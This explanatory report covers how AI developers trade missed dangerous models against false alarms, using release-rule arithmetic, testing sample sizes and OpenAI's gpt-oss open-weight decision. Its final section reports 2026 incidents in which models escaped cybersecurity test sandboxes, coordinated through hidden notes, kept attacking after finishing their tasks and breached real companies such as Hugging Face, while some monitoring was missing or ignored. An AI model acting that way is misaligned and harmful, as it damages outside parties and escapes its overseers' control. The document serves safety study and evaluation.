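# Weighing the costs of missed dangerous AI models against false alarms

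## Two kinds of mistake and the rule for trading one against the other

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone cause harm on a very large scale. The usual worries are biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and AI systems that speed up AI research beyond what people can supervise. Companies use the results to help decide whether to release each model in the ordinary way or restrict it. They can restrict a model by adding safeguards (measures that limit misuse or theft, such as filters on requests and checks on accounts), delaying the release, or keeping the model in-house.

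The tests are imperfect, so a developer can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is when it judges a dangerous model safe enough and treats it accordingly. A false alarm is when it restricts a model that was never dangerous. The developer can reduce misses by reacting to weaker signs of danger, but it will then restrict more harmless models too. Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss, and the answer depends on how bad each error is.

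### Tests and triggers

A dangerous-capability test sets a task that stands in for a harmful one. The simplest kind is a list of questions about a topic like biological weapons. A harder kind puts the model inside a simulated company network and records how far it gets. The most direct kind measures uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that such a trial compare people using ordinary tools like web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The uplift ratio is the score of people with the model divided by the score of people without it. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they have to use a harmless proxy, and it is uncertain how well results on the proxy predict results on the real task.

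A result has consequences only if the developer has tied an action to it. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) describes these arrangements as if-then commitments: if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not. The "if" half is the trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each area of risk. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" if it could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards while it is still developing the model, and must halt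 further development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would look like. The framework is aimed at harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models and 50 of them are truly dangerous. That 5% is the base rate, the share of dangerous cases before anyone runs a test. Suppose also that the test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. (All three figures are invented for the arithmetic, and no developer tests 1,000 frontier models, but whole numbers are easier to follow than probabilities.) If the developer restricts every model that the test flags and releases the rest, there are four possible outcomes:

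| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | 40 (hits) | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Safe model | 95 (false alarms) | 855 (correct clearances) | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 30% | 1.2% | 5% |

A developer with one model and one test result cares about the bottom row. Of the 865 models with a clean result, 10 (1.2%) are dangerous. Of the 135 flagged models, 40 (30%) are dangerous. Either result moves the estimate far from the original 5%.

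Even so, 95 of the 135 alarms are false, about seven in ten, though nobody has blundered. Safe models outnumber dangerous ones nineteen to one, so a 10% error rate on the safe ones produces more alarms than an 80% success rate on the dangerous ones. A developer with a long record of restricting models that turned out harmless may have been too cautious, or it may have been in the same situation. We can't tell which from the record alone, because a dangerous model that stays restricted causes no harm either.

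### The release rule

Call the chance that the model is dangerous, after testing, P. Let M be the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm, each measured against what the right decision would have cost. A developer that releases the model expects to lose P × M. A developer that restricts it expects to lose (1 − P) × A. So it should release only if

P × M ≤ (1 − P) × A

Now divide both sides by A and write L for M/A. This is the loss ratio, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The condition becomes P × L ≤ 1 − P, and moving the P terms to one side gives

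P ≤ 1 / (1 + L)

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same rule, where L is how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to cause an unnecessary delay.

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer may release a model whose chance of being dangerous is at most 1 in 51, or 2.0%. In the example, that chance is 1.2% after a clean result, so the developer can release the model. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the limit falls to 1 in 101, just under 1%, and the developer can no longer release the model after a clean result. After an alarm, the chance is 30%, so the developer should restrict the model in both cases, as it should whenever a miss is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

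Adding up the costs over all 1,000 models leads to the same place. Here one false alarm costs one unit:

| Policy | Total cost at L = 50 | Total cost at L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Release every model | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Restrict every model | 950 | 950 |
| Follow the test | 595 | 1,095 |

At L = 50, following the test is the best policy by a good margin. At L = 100, the developer does better to restrict every model, including the 950 harmless ones, and the test is useless because no result would change that decision. The switch happens at an L of about 85. A slightly better test can change the decision at L = 100. If it caught 83% of dangerous models instead of 80%, a clean result would again justify release. People who agree that misses are far worse than false alarms can therefore still disagree about whether to release a particular model, even if their values of L are not far apart.

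M is an expected cost, because a dangerous model on the open market may never reach anyone able and willing to misuse it. If a miss has a one in ten chance of leading to a $100 billion catastrophe, M is $10 billion. If L is 100, a false alarm then costs $100 million. Anyone who thinks the dollar figure understates the harm of a catastrophe can raise M.

### Why dangerous models pass tests

In the example, the developer knew that its test catches 80% of dangerous models, but in practice developers seldom know this rate. One way to measure it is to run the test on a model known to have the capability. Laboratories routinely build such reference models, according to Kaur, but almost none report how often their tests catch them.

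Tests probably miss some of what a model can do, because a model that fails a task may only have lacked the right tools or instructions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from computer security. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common class of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests set a lower bound on a model's abilities but cannot set an upper one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that most assessments lean towards underestimating the worst case.

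A test can also miss a dangerous model by chance. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, repeatedly ran AI agents, which act inside software instead of only answering questions, through the same simulated office tasks. In each task, the agent could do irreversible damage, for instance by pushing through a change that needed a board's approval. In 13 pairings of a model with a task where damage sometimes occurred, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time. The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, skipped the approval step in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester would need 18 independent runs to bring the chance of missing the behavior below 5%. The samples are small, and skipping an approval is very different from helping build a weapon, but the same arithmetic applies to any danger that appears only some of the time.

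The catch rate also varies from one dangerous model to another. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat testing as a search along a scale of danger, where the further a model has gone past a trigger, the more likely testers are to notice that it has crossed. If sensitivity is the same all along the scale, a set of tests that catches 80% of models at some distance past the trigger catches only about 55% of those half as far past. Tests will usually miss a model that has only just crossed, and because developers release new models every few months, many models will at some point be in that position.

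### How much testing a high loss ratio requires

Kaur's main contribution is to turn L into a number of trials. In each trial, the tester gives the model one prompt and scores whether it produced something harmful. The calculation compares a hypothetical dangerous model, which produces harm at some rate p, with an acceptable one, which produces it at half that rate. Each harmless answer is slightly more likely to come from the acceptable model, so it lowers the odds of danger a little, multiplying them by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2). The release rule, stated in terms of odds, requires the odds of danger to fall to 1 in L or lower. With L at 100, a tester who starts from even odds therefore needs enough harmless answers in a row to shrink the odds a hundredfold.

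| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Trials needed, all of them clean |
|---|---|
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur audited has 2,100 prompts, which is more than enough for the first row but far too few for the other two. Those rows assume even odds, which is a pessimistic starting point. Starting from the 5% base rate in the worked example, the same formula gives about 330 trials for a 1% harm rate and about 33,000 for a 0.01% rate, so the rarer harm still needs a hundred times as much testing. The harms that make L high may well be rare, though Kaur says that nobody has measured the true rates for weapons of mass destruction.

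These figures assume that the acceptable model produces harm half as often as the unacceptable one, which makes the two hard to tell apart. If the acceptable model never produced harm, the figures would roughly halve. The formula also assumes that every trial is independent, but real test suites contain many rewordings of a few basic prompts, so they need more trials. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur estimates that each prompt is worth only about 0.29 of an independent one, so 915 trials become more than 3,000. The formula doesn't account for whether test prompts resemble what real users or attackers will type.

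As an alternative to more prompts, Kaur considers campaigns in which a skilled team attacks the model repeatedly, adjusting each attempt in light of the last. If such campaigns succeeded against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, three failed campaigns would be enough to satisfy the rule at L = 100 from even odds. Those success rates are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure them, which brings back the problem of the unreported catch rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe a smaller reduction in testing in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* Testers who check the running total as they go, and stop once it is decisive, can use up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also reexamined published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of a missing capability had too few trials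 to support the policy claims attached to them.

For uplift trials, Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a miss is worse than a false alarm, so researchers should recruit enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be concerning, while keeping the chance of a false positive at 5%. With those figures, a clean result in the worked example leaves a 0.28% chance of danger, which permits release at L = 100 and well beyond. Half the alarms would be true. This test is much better than the one in the example, but it only makes the two error rates equal, and Vaccaro and colleagues do not say how much worse they consider a miss.

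### What an alarm costs

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the developer responds, though the discussion so far has treated it as fixed. Responses range from extra monitoring, through filters and limited access, to delaying or halting the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the milder responses: sealed-off computing environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and protections against misuse once the public has it.

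OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in the summer of 2026 shows the size of some of these burdens. On 7 August the company decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, though it had not yet established this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which also followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI extended its monitoring, which took computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run whatever was being monitored. It paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold when it published the account on 18 August. OpenAI would have borne all of these burdens even if Astra had turned out to be harmless.

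The company concluded otherwise. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, made Astra the first model the company placed at the Critical level, with a requirement for stronger safeguards. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that OpenAI released it two days later. An alarm at the highest level of OpenAI's own scale led the company to slow training and strengthen safeguards before launching the model.

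Responses differ greatly in the losses they impose, so each has its own loss ratio and threshold. Suppose L = 50 for a delay, which is then not justified after the clean result in the worked example. Suppose also that monitoring imposes a twentieth of the loss that a delay does and would prevent half the harm from a miss. The ratio for monitoring is then 50 × 20 × ½, or 500, and monitoring is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 0.2%. The clean result left a 1.2% chance, so the developer should release this model and monitor it. Karnofsky has a similar test for protections in general, which is that the expected damage they prevent should exceed the losses they impose, including the benefits that people go without while a model is delayed or restricted.

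OpenAI applies something like this logic on a small scale in its internal monitoring. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing one job causes little disruption, so OpenAI presumes the alert is real until the teams show otherwise. The same presumption would be far more disruptive if it halted a whole model for an unknown length of time.

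### The numbers in dispute

The algebra is mostly uncontroversial, but people disagree about its inputs, beginning with the base rate. The record of dangerous models is short and goes out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. Less than a year and a half later it had a model at the Critical level. A base rate estimated from the first period would have been too low for the second, and such an error can change the decision. If the base rate in the worked example is 10% instead of 5%, a clean result leaves a 2.4% chance that the model is dangerous, which is too high to permit release at L = 50.

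The harm from missing a dangerous model is even harder to estimate. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of attempted misuses by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central figure. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to support any number. They also adjust the estimated harm for how an AI model is released. Limited access lowers it, and publishing the model's parameters can raise it above the level for ordinary public access, even before considering that published parameters can't be recalled.

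Perhaps because these numbers are so uncertain, developers have mostly set their triggers without showing a calculation. Anterola and colleagues call the existing triggers ad hoc, with limited justification, and Karnofsky noted in 2024 that companies published theirs without explaining how they arrived at them. Every trigger still implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. A developer that restricts models only once it thinks the chance of danger has reached 10% is acting as though a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm. Who should choose that ratio is as much a political question as a technical one, because the developer bears most of the losses from delays, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

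People also disagree about how much harm a false alarm does. Computing power and weeks of delay are fairly easy to count, but it is harder to measure lost customers, forgone research and bad rules that outlive their purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes the overall problem as an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

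Finally, the rule treats each decision as independent of the others, which may be wrong. If false alarms make people less willing to act on later alarms (the cry-wolf effect), some of the harm from a false alarm comes later. In the worked example, a developer whose staff came to ignore every second alarm would stop only 40% of dangerous models using the same test, and its misses would rise from 10 to 30.

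## OpenAI's 2025 open-weight release, a decision that cannot be undone

The release rule doesn't account for the option to delay the decision. A developer that is unsure whether to release or restrict a model can wait and test it more. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2025 with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters, or weights, the developer publishes for anyone to download, run and alter.

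OpenAI had planned the release for June but first postponed it for a reason unrelated to safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive, attributed the delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025). On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, Altman postponed it again for more safety testing and set no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025).

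The company published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, less than four weeks later. Many people can run them, because the larger one fits on a single data-center graphics processor and the smaller one on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company cannot add safeguards or cut off access if attackers retrain a published model to do harm, whereas it could do both for a model offered through its own servers.

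### What OpenAI tested before publishing

Developers of other open models had estimated the danger by reporting how often their models refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this method is flawed because an attacker can change the model after downloading it. Their team at OpenAI therefore trained a private copy of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and tested that copy. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They left out AI self-improvement because they thought the model was nowhere near the trigger in that area.

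They measured the copy against OpenAI's "High" trigger by comparing it with o3, a hosted model that the company had already judged below that level. They also compared it with the strongest open models of the time, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, the retrained copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's benchmarks and trailed it on the rest. It remained below expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1. In cybersecurity, the copy scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

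This is a much better test than counting refusals, but it depends heavily on o3 having been a safe model to compare against, and o3 was close to the "High" threshold. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods under a nondisclosure agreement. It noted that o3 already exceeded expert baselines in three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests error-finding in laboratory protocols, so the conclusion seemed to depend heavily on that one benchmark. METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds, fixed in advance, but did not share them, so outsiders know that gpt-oss fell below the threshold but not where the threshold is.

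The review was also narrow. OpenAI asked only for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was wise. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR also did not have to consider actors with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result. OpenAI could stop a start-up from doing this with a hosted model, but not with published weights as long as copies exist.

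The study's conclusion also becomes less reliable over time. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their supporting software simple, so they may have underestimated the worst case. People will keep developing better software and training methods, which they can apply to weights published in 2025. The gains can be large. GPT-4 Turbo became much better at exploiting software flaws with no change to the model itself. A developer that hosts a model can retest it as methods improve and withdraw it if necessary, but the developer of an open-weight model has to assess the risk correctly before publishing, because it cannot withdraw the weights afterward.

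### Why waiting has a value

A developer that delays releasing a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't recall them once they are published. Two papers analyzed choices like this, where only one option can be reversed. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when the value of preserving it is uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who build the road can't get the forests back, but if they wait, they can still build it later, when they may know more.

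Making an irreversible choice gives up the ability to decide later. Economists call the value of that ability option value. The OECD defines a narrower term, quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Option value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Henry proved, without assuming risk aversion, that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often.

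An invented example shows how this changes the release rule. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous. Publishing its weights brings $100 million of benefits if it is safe and does $4 billion of net harm if it is dangerous. Withholding them permanently brings neither benefit nor harm. A miss is then 40 times as bad as a false alarm, so the rule permits release if the chance of danger is at most 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. This model's chance is below that limit, so it can be released. Publishing is worth $18 million on average (0.98 × $100 million − 0.02 × $4 billion).

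If the example has a second period, the developer can wait a month and run more tests before deciding. Waiting loses $5 million in benefits if the model is safe.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $18.0 million |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | $13.1 million |
| Wait, with tests that catch half of dangerous models | $53.1 million |
| Wait, with tests that catch every dangerous model | $93.1 million |
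| Offer hosted access now, withdraw it if the model proves dangerous | $96.0 million |

Although the model passed the release rule, publishing it at once is a mistake if another month of testing is likely to be informative. Even weak tests justify waiting if they catch more than about 6% of dangerous models, because a month's delay costs little compared with a 2% chance of losing $4 billion. This assumes the tests never flag a safe model.

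The last row is for a hosted model, which stays on the developer's own computers. It assumes the same benefits, and that the developer discovers any danger within a month, by which time the model has done $100 million of harm. Immediate release is then slightly better than even a perfect month of testing. The chance of danger and the harm from a dangerous model that nobody stops are the same as before. The only difference is that the developer can withdraw the model, so a standard of evidence that suits a hosted model can be too low for an open-weight one.

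Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, showed that an investor should start an irreversible project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of what the investor would learn by waiting. By that standard, a developer should keep testing a model only as long as the results could change its decision about release.

### The catastrophic-harm principle

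The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought option value into the debate about precaution in environmental law. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that regulators facing an uncertain and irreversible loss should be willing to pay to keep their choices open. The precaution is whichever action leaves more choices for later. For climate change that can mean acting early, because the damage builds up while governments wait, whereas for an open-weight model it means withholding the weights.

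*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) makes a separate argument, one that doesn't depend on learning, that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case where catastrophe is possible. One ground is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Another is that political actors put off precautions whose costs are immediate and whose benefits come much later. The third is the distinction between risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, and uncertainty, where they can't.

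All of these apply to an AI developer about to publish a model. The developer loses users and attention as soon as it delays, whereas the catastrophe that a delay might prevent is remote and would mostly harm other people. It also has no good way to estimate the chance of danger, and without an estimate it can't apply the release rule. Such a developer could reasonably lean further towards caution than its best guess would justify, though it is hard to say how much further, and the principle doesn't specify an amount.

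### Objections to waiting

Delay also causes irreversible losses. Sunstein concedes this at the outset with the example of an Alaskan oil project that starts five years late, leaving people without the oil when they would otherwise have had it. Publishing gpt-oss had benefits too. The larger model came close to o3 on OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, and OpenAI argued that open models could matter especially in global health, where cost and privacy rule out many hosted services. The August release came too late to help patients who needed good advice in July.

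Defenders of delay usually argue that such losses are real but much smaller than a catastrophe. The example already counts them, at $5 million a month, but that figure could be too low. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, treats reversibility as a matter of degree and warns that a delay can miss a window of opportunity. If the month had cost the developer in the example $85 million instead, even perfect tests would not have made the wait worthwhile. A delay of a few weeks seems unlikely to have been so damaging for gpt-oss, since people could already use hosted models and several capable open ones.

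Another objection to waiting is that the developer may learn nothing, in which case a month's delay in the example wastes $4.9 million on average. OpenAI does seem to have learned something from its testing. After METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI reported that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, making models look more dangerous than they were. It reran every model on a corrected version, which reduced the risk of a false alarm. While OpenAI was still testing, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 also came out, and they were strong enough in biology that gpt-oss no longer stood out among open models.

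But no amount of internal testing can show what strangers will do with the weights. A period of hosted access would show what people ask for and which safeguards they try to get around, while the developer can still change course. It would show much less about what a well-funded group could achieve by retraining the model. Once the developer can answer the remaining questions only by publishing the weights, option value is no longer a reason to wait, and the developer has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

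Restrictions can also outlast the reasons for them. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* points out that governments rarely remove regulations, so option value can count against regulating early. This is a good argument about statutes, but it has less force against a company's own postponement, which OpenAI ended in 25 days.

The most serious objection is that a small chance of an enormous loss can justify almost any restriction. If the harm in the example were $4 trillion instead of $4 billion, the highest acceptable chance of danger would fall to 1 in 40,001, or 0.0025%. A pass on a test that catches 95% of dangerous models and clears 95% of safe ones would lower a 2% chance of danger to about 0.1%, still about forty times too high. The developer would have to withhold the model whatever the test result, along with every later model that had a similar starting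 estimate.

The same reasoning could also seem to require publication, because there is a tiny chance that a withheld model might have helped to stop a pandemic. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes this criticism of the strongest form of the precautionary principle, under which an activity needs regulation even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein calls this form "literally paralyzing" because it also forbids doing nothing, which has its own risks.

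Defenders of precaution can drop its strong form and require that a precaution be worth its cost, as the United Nations climate convention does by asking for cost-effective measures. They can also reply that waiting is never worth more than the expected loss it might avert. In the original example that loss is $80 million, so even a perfect answer is worth waiting for only if it arrives within about 16 months. This reply works for a possible loss of $4 billion but not for one of $4 trillion, where the expected loss is $80 billion and would justify a very long wait.

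For losses on that scale, it is probably better to question the 2%. A developer that fears a catastrophe should be able to describe how someone could cause one with this model, and what test results would indicate that it is possible. In its worst-case study, OpenAI tried to do this for novices seeking biological weapons and for skilled computer attackers. Developers who require a plausible path will sometimes miss a dangerous model because nobody thought of the danger. Without that requirement, though, the size of the imagined loss would decide every case in advance, and testing would have no purpose.

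### The comparison with models already available

OpenAI gave particular weight to gpt-oss's marginal risk, which is how much harm it would add to what people could already do with other models. An attacker who can download an equally capable model from another company gains little from a new one, so a miss does less harm than it would if the new model were the only one of its kind.

The effect on the release rule can be large. If nine-tenths of the $4 billion harm would happen anyway with rival models, publishing adds $400 million of harm. A miss is then four times as bad as a false alarm, and the acceptable chance of danger rises from 2.4% to 20%. But rival models can also provide the benefits. If nine-tenths of the $100 million benefit would also arrive without the new model, a false alarm costs only $10 million, a miss is again 40 times as bad, and the acceptable chance of danger returns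 to 2.4%. Taking rival models into account therefore favors publication only if the new model adds proportionately more benefit than harm. Wallace and colleagues compared the dangers of gpt-oss with those of other open models in some detail, but the health results that OpenAI highlighted were mostly comparisons with its own hosted models.

OpenAI retrained its own model for harm but not its rivals', because it lacked the capacity to retrain them all. Wallace and colleagues therefore underestimated the worst case for the other open models, and the true margin between them and gpt-oss is probably smaller than the measured one. Some of the scores were also uncertain by several percentage points, which makes small margins hard to measure in either direction.

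Even with perfect measurements, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If each new open model were 5% more capable of helping an attacker than the best one before it, the fifteenth would be about twice as capable as the model they all started from, yet no developer would have found a large marginal risk. Since nobody can withdraw the earlier weights, the baseline never falls. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves, and advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. OpenAI did both for gpt-oss, by testing it against the "High" trigger. A developer that considered only marginal risk could keep releasing models well beyond that trigger.

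The comparison also makes one company's standards depend on what other companies do. Anterola and colleagues cite OpenAI's use of marginal risk as an example, and warn that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers, others come under pressure to match it. Some companies' policies explicitly allow them to relax safeguards when rivals do. Besides any harm people cause with the model itself, a careless release therefore lowers the estimated harm from a missed dangerous model for every developer that releases one afterwards.

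It is easier to show that people alter open models than to measure how much harm people have done with them since 2025. Wallace and colleagues noted that many open models already had publicly available "uncensored" versions, so attackers may not need the skill to make their own. They also cited reports of attackers using language models to write phishing messages and software exploits. Those reports date from 2024 and early 2025, before gpt-oss came out, and they concern language models in general, so they don't show how much open models contributed.

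Better figures will be hard to get. OpenAI can monitor how people use a model on its own servers, which could reveal a danger it had missed before release. It can't monitor gpt-oss on other people's computers, so it would have to rely on victims and investigators, who may never find out which model an attacker used.

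## The test breakouts of 2026 and what undetected dangers have cost so far

The best-documented misses so far involve models that developers were still testing. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got out of cybersecurity tests and broke into the computers of outside organizations. In a typical test, a model has to break into a practice machine and bring back a hidden string of text, called a flag. Developers usually switch off the safeguards to measure what a model can do without them.

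### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the test setting "highly isolated". The models were supposed to reach anything outside it only through an internal service for installing software.

The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Stuck agents (separate running copies of the models) began leaving notes for one another on the installation service, then used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, from 11 to 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and copied credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.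 About 700 agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Most already had their flags but kept attacking because they had read that the public version of the test also checks how a model found the flag. OpenAI's version did not include that check.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and did not yet know whose AI was responsible. Its staff also ran into false alarms when they tried to analyze the attack with other companies' commercial AI models. The safeguards blocked their requests as if they came from the hackers, so the staff used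 an open-weight model instead.

OpenAI connected the breach to its own tests on 20 July, but it had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June responders traced a monitoring alert to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked the installation service offline, and OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. The company made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

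The decision of 27 June is the clearest miss in the episode, because the alarm was correct and OpenAI would have lost little by stopping one test. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI has since shut down the research model and now requires this monitoring when models this capable use tools in tests.

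Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the June decision.

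### Breaches found at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three breaches within two days and described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, which the first search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reported it in September.

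In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic believed this, but it had misunderstood its arrangement with Irregular, the company that built the tests, and the model could reach the internet.

| Model | How it reached a real target | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | It accidentally cut off its practice target, and a fault in the test kept it from quitting | It took control of a machine and read one person's personal information |
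| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | It downloaded user records and deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software in a public code library, hoping the fictional company would install it | Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Its practice target shut down on schedule, so it looked for another | It broke into one company's systems and downloaded files |

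The library removed the malicious software within an hour. The internal model stopped by itself once it recognized a real company. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. The Opus 4.6 breach in January went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic notified the victims and added monitors that halt a test if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

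Meta and Google had also hired Irregular. A Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving Meta's Muse Spark model internet access (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The model changed its victim's internal systems (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). In May, Google's Gemini got into three companies' websites, mistaking them for part of the exercise, Google told reporters (The Straits Times, 2026, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google did not disclose the breaches for months.

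### What the developers misjudged

These companies ran the hacking tests because they expected the models to be good at hacking, so they had not underestimated the models' abilities. They wrongly trusted that the test environment was sealed, or that a model would behave acceptably if it was not.

In July Anthropic called its three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had arguably been reasonable to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgment, at least for Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so only 1% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward carrying on.

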